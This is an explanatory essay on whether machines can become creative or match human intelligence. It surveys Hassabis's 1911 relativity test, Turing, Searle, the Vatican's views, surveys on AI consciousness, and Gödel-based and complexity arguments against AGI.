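Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training an AI system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* records that he had earlier asked whether a system could invent the game of Go rather than just play it well. He does not think solving existing conjectures is enough and wants AI to propose groundbreaking new ones, according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*.

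A system that passed the test would have produced a great theory that was not in its training data, which would refute the claim that trained systems can only rearrange existing work. But the testers would have to avoid revealing the theory by accident. A later preface in a scanned book could reveal it, and so could a prompt that told the system to think about gravity, acceleration and curved geometry.

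The 1911 cutoff is also a strange choice, because by Zahavy's own account Einstein had his idea about the falling observer in 1907, and by 1911 he had published work based on it. The training data would therefore contain the step that Zahavy believes an LLM cannot take. A 1906 cutoff would test whether a system could take that step. With the 1911 cutoff, the system would still have to realize that gravity is the curvature of spacetime and find the equations, which would be extraordinary, but much of that is the kind of work Zahavy thinks LLMs could plausibly do.

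Failing the test would prove much less than passing it, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too. Elon Musk objected that the test measures superintelligence, not AGI, according to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. His objection goes too far if superintelligence means surpassing the best people in virtually every domain, since general relativity is one achievement in one domain. But he is right that most people could not pass, so the test is for what Legg calls full AGI, not minimal AGI.

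People have already trained models on old texts. *GPT-1905* has 3.29 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and learned from about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers published before 1905, so its training data doesn't include special relativity. According to Monitor.hr's *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina*, the Machina Mirabilis project tried and failed to get AI with early twentieth-century knowledge to discover relativity and quantum physics.

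*Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) describes a larger model built by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford. The model has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. It cannot be used for Hassabis's test, because general relativity was well known by 1931.

Leading modern models learn from many trillions of tokens, so the failure of these small ones is weak evidence about what the method could do at full scale. The test may be impossible to run at that scale, because the supply of text from 1911 or earlier is fixed. Developers could add reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, but they would have to keep later physics out of the problems and the grading.

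Other tests don't need a historical model. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn landmark discoveries into puzzles without the technical terms and ask models to reconstruct the solutions. This is much cheaper than training a historical model, but the solutions may still be in the training data, and a model might recognize a problem despite the rewording. Wolf suggests using a recent discovery that a model should not know about. That test wouldn't require old text, but the testers would have to wait for a discovery comparable to relativity.

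Einstein saw that gravity needed a new theory even though Newton's worked so well. A test that tells the system which problem to solve leaves out this part of what he did. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, but the physicist Suvrat Raju says current models lack "scientific taste", the ability to choose a question worth investigating. Hassabis's test could measure this ability too, if the testers gave the system the physics of Einstein's time and did not mention gravity.

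## Does creativity require understanding, experience or intention?

A person can accept that a machine made something new and good and still deny that the machine was creative. According to the inner-life version of the creativity objection, a creator has to understand the work, feel something while making it or mean something by it, and machines do none of these. Impressive works can't refute this objection, because it concerns how they were made. For the same reason, it is hard to conclude from the objection what machines will never be able to do.

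### A sonnet written from feeling

Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon in Manchester, made the objection in a 1949 lecture, "The Mind of Mechanical Man", published in the *British Medical Journal*. Garrison, Morton and Norman's *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography* credits the lecture with inspiring Turing's 1950 paper. In the passage Turing quotes, Jefferson refused to agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine could write a sonnet or a concerto out of "thoughts and emotions felt", not by putting symbols together at random, and also know that it had written it. Jefferson thought no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused, though it could easily give artificial signals of such feelings.

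He requires a machine to write a sonnet and to write it because of what it feels. Anyone can read the sonnet, but a machine that wrote as well as Shakespeare would still not meet his demand if it had no feelings or if they played no part in the writing.

Turing replied that, taken to its extreme, this view means the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking. By the same standard, nobody could be sure that anyone else thinks. He granted that this position, known as solipsism, may be the most logical one to hold, but said that it makes conversation difficult and that people usually follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

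Turing then imagined an oral examination to find out whether a machine understood its sonnet or had learned it like a parrot. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Dickens's Mr. Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas. Turing did not think Jefferson would dismiss such answers as an "easy contrivance". He thought the phrase better fit a machine playing a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

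Turing also thought that a machine could be the subject of its own operations, for example by helping to write its own programs or predicting how a change to its structure would affect it. This is one sense in which a machine could know it had written a sonnet, though Jefferson presumably meant conscious awareness.

The reply works well against anyone who demands certainty about a machine's mind, but less well against someone who only wants good evidence. People judge each other's minds on more than conversation. They have similar brains and a common ancestry, and babies cry in pain before anyone has taught them the word. An LLM learned to write about grief from people who had felt it, and might write the same sentences whether or not it felt anything, so its words are weaker evidence of feeling than a person's. This criticism supports doubt about machine minds rather than confident denial,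 because weak evidence that a machine feels is not evidence that it doesn't.

Turing expected that most people who made Jefferson's argument would give it up rather than become solipsists. Few seem to have felt forced to choose between the two. LLMs can now discuss the word choices in a poem they have just written, yet few Americans told YouGov in the spring of 2026 that any AI system was already conscious. Most people extend the polite convention to each other but not to machines. Turing did not deny that consciousness is mysterious, but he thought nobody had to solve the mystery to find out how well a machine could do in his test.

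### The Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle attacked the idea that good answers prove understanding. His 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* was about programs that answered questions on short stories, and about the claim that such programs literally understood what they read. His thought experiment goes like this:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits locked in a room with a rulebook in English. It tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in response to those that come in, and identifies them purely by their shapes.
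2. People outside pass in a story and some questions about it, all in Chinese. Searle does not know that they are a story and questions.
3. He follows the rules and passes symbols back. The rules are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's.
4. He still does not understand a word of Chinese.
5. A computer running the same program has nothing that Searle lacks, since it also handles symbols according to formal rules.
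6. Therefore, running the program is not enough to make anything understand Chinese.

Searle later gave a shorter version of the argument. He said that programs consist of rules about the forms of symbols (syntax), while minds have thoughts that are about something (semantics). Syntax is not enough for semantics, so running a program is not enough for having a mind.

Defenders of the "systems reply" accept that the man does not understand Chinese, but argue that the whole system, made up of the man, the rulebook and his notes, may understand it. Similarly, no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese, even though the speaker does.

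Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics respond that the man's head would now contain two thinkers. Asked about the story in English, he would know nothing about it, but the memorized program would produce the right answer to the same question in Chinese. Searle found this absurd. But his answer assumes that a person must understand whatever any system inside them understands. That is not obvious, since people are unaware of much of what their brains do.

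The scene is also difficult to imagine accurately. Suppose the rulebook is an LLM with 13 billion parameters, the size of the talkie model trained on old texts. Producing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, or 26 billion operations. A man who did one operation per second without sleeping would need more than 800 years for each token. This does not refute Searle, because his principle does not depend on speed. But a reader who pictures a man sorting a few cards, and feels sure that nothing in the room understands Chinese, has pictured something very unlike this program.

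Supporters of the "robot reply" concede that a program with no connection to the world may not understand anything. They propose putting the computer in a robot that sees through cameras, moves around and picks things up, so that its symbol for a hamburger is connected to actual hamburgers. Searle replied that the camera's signals would reach the man in the room as more meaningless symbols, and that the symbols he sent out would move the robot's arm without his knowing it. He also pointed out that by adding these connections, supporters give up the original claim that a program alone is enough for understanding.

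The best response to Searle combines the two replies. The system now includes the cameras and the arm, and its symbols have meaning because of how they connect to things, regardless of what the man in the middle knows. Many philosophers explain the meaning of human words and thoughts in a similar way. Someone who accepts this kind of explanation for people needs a further reason to reject it for robots.

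Searle's argument, even if it is right, shows only that running a program is not sufficient for understanding. He thought that the brain is itself a machine, which produces understanding through its biology, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could understand too. He would therefore have rejected the third premise of the creativity objection, that no possible machine can have the missing feature.

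### Kelly and the composer

Sean Dorrance Kelly, a philosopher at Harvard, puts less weight on what happens inside a machine than on the people around it. In a 2019 essay for *MIT Technology Review*, he argued that creative achievement depends on the standards of a human community. His main example is Arnold Schoenberg, the composer who gave up traditional keys and later developed a new method of composing with all twelve notes of the scale. Kelly thinks Schoenberg was a great innovator because people could see in his music a vision of how things should be and came to accept it, not only because his method was new.

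Kelly's view adds a social condition to what Boden calls transformational creativity. A program could easily produce rules for composing that nobody had used before, but Kelly would not count that as a creative achievement unless people could treat the program as having a view about what music ought to be. He thinks that people who treated it that way would be giving up a responsibility of their own. He accepts that machines can excel at Go, where the rules determine who has won, but in music the community has to decide whether a change is an improvement.

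Kelly also concedes that his claim is not absolute, because it depends on the norms that people let govern their culture. If a community sets the standards for what counts as a creative achievement, it could change them to include machines, and it might well do so after hearing enough good music by machines. People also admire works without knowing much about who made them. For example, nobody knows who composed *Beowulf* or what the poet hoped to change about poetry. Kelly could answer that readers at least assume a human poet, and would think differently if they learned there had never been one.

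On that answer, whether a work counts as a creative achievement depends on its author rather than on the work itself. If Schoenberg and a machine had independently written identical scores, Kelly would have reason to call only Schoenberg's a creative achievement, even though the music would be the same.

Turing seems to have cared less about whether the audience was human. Jefferson later recalled Turing saying that a machine might not write a sonnet that Jefferson could understand, but would soon write one that another computer might enjoy. By Kelly's reasoning, such a sonnet could count as a creative achievement only if the computers formed a community with its own standards.

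### The Catholic view of intelligence

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025) is a note on how human intelligence differs from AI, by the two Vatican departments responsible for doctrine and for culture and education. It concedes more about AI's performance than many secular critics do. The note says that AI trained on the results of human creativity can produce new works with a speed and skill that often rival or surpass people's. AI can also find solutions that its programmers did not foresee, something machines cannot do according to the popular version of Lovelace's remark. Yet the note holds that AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think".

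Their reason is that the word "intelligence" has two meanings. In AI research, a system counts as intelligent if it gives appropriate responses, however it arrives at them. In people, according to the Vatican, intelligence belongs to the whole person, a unity of body and soul. Following Thomas Aquinas, the two departments distinguish *ratio*, or step-by-step reasoning, from *intellectus*, an intuitive grasp of the truth on which reasoning depends. They add that human intelligence grows through bodily experience and relationships, and includes the ability to savor what is true, good and beautiful. They describe understanding meaning and being creative as "distinctly human" capacities, and object that the Turing test examines only specific intellectual tasks and leaves out emotions, creativity and moral and religious sensibility.

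The Vatican's note makes some claims about present AI and others about AI as such. The Vatican writes that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment or form authentic relationships, which leaves the future open. But it also writes that AI is confined to a logical and mathematical framework with "inherent limitations", which sounds permanent. Its argument that AI has no body supports only the claim about present AI, since engineers already build robots that learn from sensors and movement. Its argument from the soul could support a permanent limit for people who accept the premises, but that argument is about what a machine is, not which tasks it can do.

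The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a formal letter on Church teaching, takes up the subject. Leo signed it on May 15, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, an earlier pope's encyclical on workers and industry. The statement about love and friendship that most Americans agreed with in YouGov's poll comes from Leo's letter. The statement is about inner experience, so even a machine that wrote wonderfully about love would not disprove it.

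In 1950, Turing answered an older theological argument that machines cannot think because God gives souls only to people. He said this argument seriously restricts God's omnipotence, since God could give a soul to an elephant if He saw fit, presumably along with a brain good enough to serve it, and could do the same for a machine. People who built thinking machines would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do when they have children. Turing called this mere speculation and was not impressed by theological arguments, but it is a good reply to a believer who says a thinking machine is impossible. The believer can still say that God's ability to give a machine a soul is no reason to think He gives one to every model that companies train.

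Another reply does not depend on theology. If only a whole person with a body and a soul can be intelligent in the Vatican's sense, then by definition software is not. This conclusion may matter a great deal for how people should treat machines and each other, but it does not conflict with forecasts of HLMI, which surveys define by what machines can do.

### From a missing inner life to a missing ability

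Suppose that every one of these critics is right about what machines lack. To conclude that a machine will never write a novel as good as the best human ones, one would need a further premise:

1. No machine has feelings.
2. *Nothing without feelings can write a novel that good.*
3. Therefore, no machine will ever write a novel that good.

Replacing "feelings" with "understanding" or "intentions" leaves the same gap. The Chinese room can't fill it, because Searle assumes in the third step that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. He needs that assumption to challenge the claim that performance proves understanding, so the thought experiment can't show that machines will always write bad Chinese.

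Searle liked to point out that a computer simulation of a fire burns nothing down, but a simulated calculation gives a real answer, and a proof found by a simulated mathematician is a proof. A poem is like a proof in this respect, because a reader gets the whole text whether or not anyone felt anything while writing it. Friendship may be more like the fire, because someone who wants a friend who cares about them would not get that from a perfect imitation of one.

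To complete the argument for poems and theories, critics would have to explain why producing good ones requires understanding, experience or intention. One possible explanation is that feelings help writers choose. A poet keeps the line that moves her, but a machine that feels nothing has to judge its lines in some other way. It could learn from records of what has moved readers before, which might work for familiar effects but fail for new ones that no reader has yet responded to. If feeling is the only reliable guide to new effects, machines without it would stay behind the best writers.

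Turing wrote that trying to make a machine enjoy strawberries and cream would be idiotic, but that its inability to enjoy them matters because it contributes to other disabilities, such as the difficulty of a machine and a person being friends in the way people are with each other. A machine that shares none of our pleasures might also misjudge what people want from a story. Zahavy's argument about Einstein's falling observer is similar, but a world model might supply the necessary information about falling without the machine feeling anything.

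These explanations can all be tested. A machine that succeeded without the inner feature would refute the claim that the feature is necessary. If machines kept failing at the tasks where feeling is supposed to help, while improving at otherwise similar ones, that would be evidence for the claim. Arguments from Gödel's theorem are different because they aim to prove a limit on performance directly.

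Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked people whether they accept a claim very close to the missing premise. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 researchers who had published in leading AI venues and a representative sample of 825 American adults. They defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, from which one perceives things and has feelings such as pleasure or pain. Respondents said which tasks an AI system without subjective experience could not do as well as a skilled human. Roughly 280 researchers and 420 members of the public judged each task.

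| Task | Researchers who said it requires experience | Public who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Compose a song that reaches the US Top 40 | 13% | 24% |
| Compose music that evokes specific complex emotions | 27% | 46% |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 16% | 26% |
| Write a book that captures the complexity of the human condition | 34% | 56% |
| Develop an important new scientific theory | 25% | 31% |
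| Chat online without the other person realizing it is an AI | 21% | 31% |
| Sentence people fairly as a judge | 33% | 61% |
| Serve as a therapist | 43% | 68% |

None of the 13 tasks had a majority of researchers saying that it requires experience. Most of the public said that the work of a judge or therapist requires it, and so does writing a profound book or making a movie that moves people to tears and laughter. Some may have meant that a judge or therapist *ought* to have experience, since the question did not clearly separate this from what the work requires.

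Both groups were about twice as likely to require experience for the profound book as for the bestseller. But Dreksler and colleagues described the profound book partly as one that makes the reader empathize deeply with the characters, and readers can report whether a book does this without knowing who or what wrote it. If a machine's novel had this effect, the 56% would have to decide either that the machine has experiences or that such a book does not require them.

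Something like this has already happened with online chat. Chatbots can pass for people, at least in short conversations, but few people have concluded that chatbots have experiences. People seem to find it easier to give up the belief that a task requires an inner life than to accept that a machine has one.

### Who says that machines will never feel or understand?

Before giving the survey's full definition of subjective experience, Dreksler and colleagues listed eight mental capacities. For each, 570 researchers and 801 members of the public chose the earliest year in which they thought some AI system would more likely than not have it. The options were 2024, 2034, "2100 or later" and "never".

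| Capacity | Researchers who said "never" | Public who said "never" |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.5% | 6% |
| Perception and awareness | 2% | 18% |
| Motivation and action | 6% | 27% |
| Subjective experience | 12% | 24% |
| Self-awareness | 14% | 31% |
| Pleasure and pain | 21% | 47% |
| Free will | 25% | 35% |
| Emotions | 26% | 52% |

About half the public thinks that AI will never have emotions, but hardly anyone thinks it will never be intelligent. Among researchers, 149 thought AI would never have emotions and three (0.5%) thought it would never be intelligent. The survey defined intelligence as being able to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments, which requires much less than matching people, and 59% of the public thought AI could already do it. The 0.5% is therefore not the share of researchers who think human-level AI is impossible. Still, few people who think AI will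 never have emotions also think it will never be intelligent in the survey's sense.

After the full definition, respondents gave the probability that an AI system with subjective experience will *never* exist. The median was 10% among researchers and 25% among the public. The averages were higher, at 29% and 37%, because a minority was much more skeptical. At least a quarter of the researchers put the chance of "never" at 50% or more, and at least a quarter of the public put it at 70% or more.

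Half of the respondents also gave probabilities for particular years. The median researcher in this half thought there was a 1% chance that an AI system with subjective experience already existed in 2024, a 25% chance that one would by 2034, and a 70% chance by 2100. The public's medians were 5%, 30% and 60%. These researchers' mean estimates were 61% that such a system would exist by 2100 and about 27% that one never would, which leaves about 12% for after 2100. The other half gave years for fixed probabilities and could not answer "never", so their forecasts may be too early.

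Wording made a difference here as well. Dreksler and colleagues asked 254 of the researchers whether AI systems that experience pain and suffering could possibly become reality at any point in the future, and 33% said no. A smaller share, 21%, answered "never" for pleasure and pain, even though that was a weaker denial, meaning that such a system will never be more likely than not. The yes-or-no question may have led people who thought the chance was tiny to answer "no", and the mention of suffering may also have made them more doubtful.

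Only 6.2% of the invited researchers ended up in the sample. The invitation mentioned only AI as the topic, which makes it less likely that people replied because they had strong opinions about machine consciousness. But the terms caused trouble, as only about half of each group said that consciousness requires subjective experience, which many philosophers would regard as true by definition.

The median respondent in each group thought that if an AI system had experiences, there was a 60% chance that people could tell. Turing's examiner relied on what the machine said, but most respondents would give more weight to scientists' opinions. About three-quarters of each group considered the opinions of neuroscientists and psychologists very or extremely important for deciding this, while 34% of researchers and 48% of the public said the same of what the system says about its own experience.

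In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on similar questions. On the Chinese room, 67% accepted or leaned toward the view that it does not understand, and 18% that it does. Bourget and Chalmers also asked which kinds of beings include some that are conscious. 3% accepted or leaned toward including current AI systems. For future AI systems, 39% did, 27% were against, and most of the rest were neutral.

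Philosophers answered before ChatGPT existed, so their opinion of current systems may have changed. Far more of them agreed with Searle about the Chinese room than ruled out conscious AI in the future. Agreeing with Searle is compatible with thinking that future AI could be conscious, since Searle himself thought an artificial machine could have a mind if it did more than run a program.

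## Is there a proof that machines can never match people?

A machine without feelings or understanding might still do everything people do, so a proof that machines can never match people has to show a limit on what any possible machine can do. Philosophers and scientists have looked for such a limit in mathematical logic, the nature of skill, the physics of complex systems and the theory of computation, but none of their arguments is a proof. The main argument on the other side, that a machine could in principle do whatever a brain does, isn't a proof either, though its premises are easier to defend.

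### Gödel's theorem and Lucas's argument

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements, stated precisely enough that a computer could check every step. It is consistent if its rules never lead to a contradiction. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that in any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, some true statements about numbers have no proof within that system.

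Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. For any such system S, he could then construct a sentence G that amounts to "S contains no proof of G". If S contained a proof of G, it could also prove the opposite of G, and would be inconsistent. So if S is consistent, it contains no proof of G, which means that G is true. Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

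The British philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued from this that minds are not machines:

1. Every machine is a physical version of some formal system.
2. If the system is consistent and includes arithmetic, the machine cannot produce its own Gödel sentence as a truth.
3. A person can see that the sentence is true.
4. Therefore, no machine is a complete model of the mind.

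Engineers could add the missing sentence to the machine as an axiom, but Lucas pointed out that this creates a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. The same happens if they add a procedure that generates an endless series of such sentences. He compared the debate to a game in which his opponent has to name a particular machine and Lucas then finds a sentence it cannot produce.

Lucas conceded that engineers would one day be able to simulate any single piece of mind-like behavior, and that machines might outdo people in nearly every respect. He admitted that the question machines fail on is "rather niggling, even trivial", but he needed only one difference to show that minds and machines are not the same. So even if he was right, forecasts of HLMI could still be correct, because no profession requires anyone to assert the Gödel sentence of their own mind.

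### Can people know that they are consistent?

Some arguments use Gödel's incompleteness theorems to try to prove that machines can never match people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, there is wide consensus that these arguments fail. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) adds that philosophers and logicians agree much less about what exactly is wrong with them.

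The standard reply, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, targets the third step. Gödel's theorem shows only that G is true *if* S is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, a person has to know that S is consistent. People have good reasons to think that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. But a formal system that captured everything a human mathematician can do might be as complicated as a brain, and nobody could tell by looking at it whether it was consistent. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded that a person may well be a machine without being able to find out which one.

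Lucas answered that people's inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". People withdraw a contradiction when they notice it, whereas in an ordinary formal system anything follows from a contradiction. He also thought people have to assume they are consistent in order to think at all. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that a necessary assumption can still be false. Lucas himself mentioned that the early, intuitive theory of sets seemed like common sense but turned out to be inconsistent.

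People also have blind spots of the same kind. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone except Lucas can assert it consistently, but that doesn't mean their minds work on different principles from his.

### Penrose's second argument

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books. The second, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), contains a version that does not require anyone to inspect a complicated system and see that it is consistent. Penrose (1996) restates this version in a reply to his critics. It begins by supposing that some formal system F captures every method of proof that people could ever use or, in short, that "I am F".

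1. I trust my own methods of proof, so if I am F, then F proves only truths.
2. Add the statement "I am F" to F, and call the result F′. If I am F, then F′ also proves only truths.
3. So if I am F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove that sentence, but I have just derived it from the assumption that I am F, which is the kind of reasoning F′ is supposed to capture.
5. Therefore, I am not F.

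The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found this argument much better than the earlier versions, but he thought the problem was the trust in its first step. A reasoner who is completely certain that her beliefs are consistent will contradict herself when she considers the sentence "I do not believe this sentence." If she believed it, she would notice that she did, and her beliefs would contradict each other. She is certain that they don't, so she concludes that she does not believe the sentence. But that is what the sentence means, so she now believes it and has contradicted herself. This reasoning does not depend on her being a computer. Chalmers concluded that people may be consistent but cannot be completely certain of it.

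Penrose answered that the contradiction disappears if the certainty covers only statements that a particular computation never stops. Gödel's sentences are of this type, but the sentence that led the reasoner into contradiction is not. Penrose described a system that accepts all the true statements of this type and no false ones, and can trust itself without contradiction.

This answer shows that complete self-trust is possible for some imaginable minds. But Penrose's example is an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no computer can answer, and the dispute is about whether human mathematicians have powers like that. Someone who thinks the mind is a computer can instead give up the claim to complete certainty. History provides some support for this, since Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colors are enough for any map, and nobody found the error until 1890.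 Penrose sets aside mistakes that mathematicians can correct and counts only what they find "unassailably" true, but the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that this word is far too vague.

Gödel was more cautious than Lucas or Penrose. He argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could ever solve. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, rigorously proves this either/or claim within a formal framework for provability and truth. Gödel believed the first alternative but did not think he could prove it. Koellner reports results by other logicians which imply that no argument for the first alternative exists within that framework, although its axioms seem to include everything Lucas and the early Penrose assumed.

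### Recent results based on Gödel

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves a related theorem, that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is accurate, and human-level if it can solve, at least some of the time, any problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

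The proof uses a program that asks the AI whether the program itself always stops. If the AI answers yes, the program runs forever. If the AI gives any other answer, the program stops at once. An accurate AI therefore cannot answer yes, so the program does stop. Anyone who trusts the AI to be accurate can work this out, but the AI can never give the right answer.

Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that this separates people from machines in general, and the same argument applies to people. Suppose a mathematician, Ines, never makes a false claim, and her colleagues trust her completely. Someone writes a program that takes Ines's prediction of whether it will stop and then does the opposite. Her colleagues can prove that it will stop, but Ines cannot say so without making her own claim false, so by this definition she is not a human-level reasoner.

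In *Provability of Consistency*, the logician Sergei Artemov (2026) raises a different objection to Lucas and Penrose. He argues that Peano arithmetic, the standard formal system for whole numbers, can prove its own consistency, contrary to the usual view. Gödel's theorem rules out a proof of a single sentence, "no number x encodes a proof that 0 = 1". Artemov argues that this sentence is stronger than consistency, because in some interpretations of Peano arithmetic x also ranges over objects beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, which encode no real proof. He replaces the sentence with an infinite list of claims, one for each ordinary number, then describes a procedure that produces a proof of each claim and proves within Peano arithmetic that the procedure always works.

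Artemov writes that his findings "dismantle the Lucas-Penrose argument". They count against Lucas's view that a consistent machine cannot assert its own consistency, if one accepts Artemov's account of what a consistency proof is. But he agrees that the single sentence expressing the consistency of Peano arithmetic remains unprovable in Peano arithmetic, so Lucas could still use that sentence against a machine. The older reply about consistency works whether or not Artemov is right.

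### Dreyfus and skills without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, based his argument on human skills. Someone who can ride a bicycle usually can't state the rules for balancing, and may not be following any. In the 1960s, programmers gave computers explicit rules, so a skill that nobody could write down as rules seemed out of reach for computers.

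Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, named three human abilities that digital programs lack: background awareness of things outside one's focus, telling the essential from the accidental, and tolerating ambiguity. Of four types of intelligent activity, he thought computers could manage only the two that do not need these abilities. He thought major progress on the other two would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the brain was the only existing model. So even in 1965 he was arguing that digital computers were limited, not that every possible machine would fail.

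His argument does not apply well to systems that learn. Nobody writes rules for balancing into a neural network, and engineers often can't extract a rule from it after training. A computer running the network follows exact rules of arithmetic, but these are not rules for riding a bicycle. Turing had already drawn a similar distinction in 1950, between rules that a person consciously follows and laws that describe how a body behaves.

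In a later paper, Dreyfus described skills as stored as "dispositions to respond" to situations rather than as representations in the mind, and he wrote that simulated neural networks share crucial features of this structure.

*Making a Mind vs. Modeling the Brain*, by Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argues that intelligence needs purposes that come from being an organism and goals picked up from a culture. It concludes that neural networks, like rule-based programs, "still have a very long way to go". LLMs have since absorbed a great deal of written culture, but they have no bodies or physical needs such as hunger. This may matter a lot for wiring a house and much less for translating a contract. Engineers can also give a learning system a body, so the objection gives more support to the claim that present methods can't match human intelligence than to the claim that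 machines never will.

*Alchemy and AI*, a course summary by Wollowski (2024), lists the four areas in which Dreyfus thought AI had stalled: game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Wollowski judged that neural networks had surpassed people in all of them except problem solving. The mathematical proofs that AI produced in 2026 make that exception doubtful.

### Landgrebe and Smith: what cannot be modeled cannot be built

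Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith do claim that no machine can achieve AGI. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argued that AGI would require the ability to converse as people do, and that no program can have this ability because no mathematical model can capture how people behave in dialogue. Chatbots have since learned to hold conversations that pass for human, at least short ones. So either the premise about mathematical models is false, or "capturing" dialogue has to mean more than producing such conversations.

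Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, give a broader version:

1. A computer can reproduce a system's behavior only if someone can obtain an adequate mathematical model of it.
2. Nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system, meaning one that evolves, depends on context and never settles into a stable set of possible states.
3. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social environment.
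4. Therefore, no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

They support the second premise with the idea of ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as averaging many cases at once. They borrow a counterexample from Ole Peters, in which a gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6 each round with equal probability. The average over many gamblers grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical gambler loses about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. After 100 rounds, the average wealth is about 131 times the original stake, while a typical gambler has about half a percent of the stake left.

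The standard guarantee in machine learning that a trained system will do well on new cases assumes that those cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this assumption always fails because human life keeps producing new kinds of situations.

But the lack of a guarantee does not make failure certain. People have no such guarantee either, and they often cope with new situations. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, and define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to such situations without preparation. They also describe themselves as strict materialists. So by their own account, the brain is a physical system that can do what they think no machine will ever do, and it developed without anyone having a mathematical model of it.

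Their first premise also assumes that matching an ability requires reproducing the system that has it. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) compares a machine's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which is wrong if the weather turns out differently. But a machine that practices medicine succeeds if patients get the right treatment, even if it would not have predicted what a particular doctor would say. Similarly, two chess players can be equally strong although neither can predict the other's moves.

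Landgrebe and Smith reply that intelligent behavior requires the whole system to work, because intoxication and brain diseases impair such behavior even when they disturb only part of the brain. This shows that brains need their parts, but another design may not need the same ones, just as airplanes don't need flapping wings to fly.

AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) lists a similar worry among its arguments that the methods of the time would not be enough. The world contains a vast number of improbable situations that may never appear in a system's training. This is a serious engineering problem, as self-driving cars illustrate. Landgrebe and Smith claim it is a permanent limit, which requires showing that no better method could overcome it.

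They also criticize the evidence that AI is becoming generally capable. They cite OpenAI's audit of 138 programming problems from a popular benchmark, which found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, as well as signs that models had seen some solutions in training. They acknowledge that bad tests do not prove AGI impossible, but they predict that tests with new, secret material will show that machines cannot cope with text sequences absent from their training data. This prediction already looks doubtful, because AI has found proofs that no one had found before, and those proofs are such sequences.

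### Van Rooij and colleagues: is learning from people too hard?

In the 2024 paper *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to prove that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. This means that the required computation grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could do it. Their theorem would not rule out AGI built in some other way.

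Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, reproduces the theorem. An idealized engineer can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D of situations and the human behavior that followed. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that does slightly better than guessing:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

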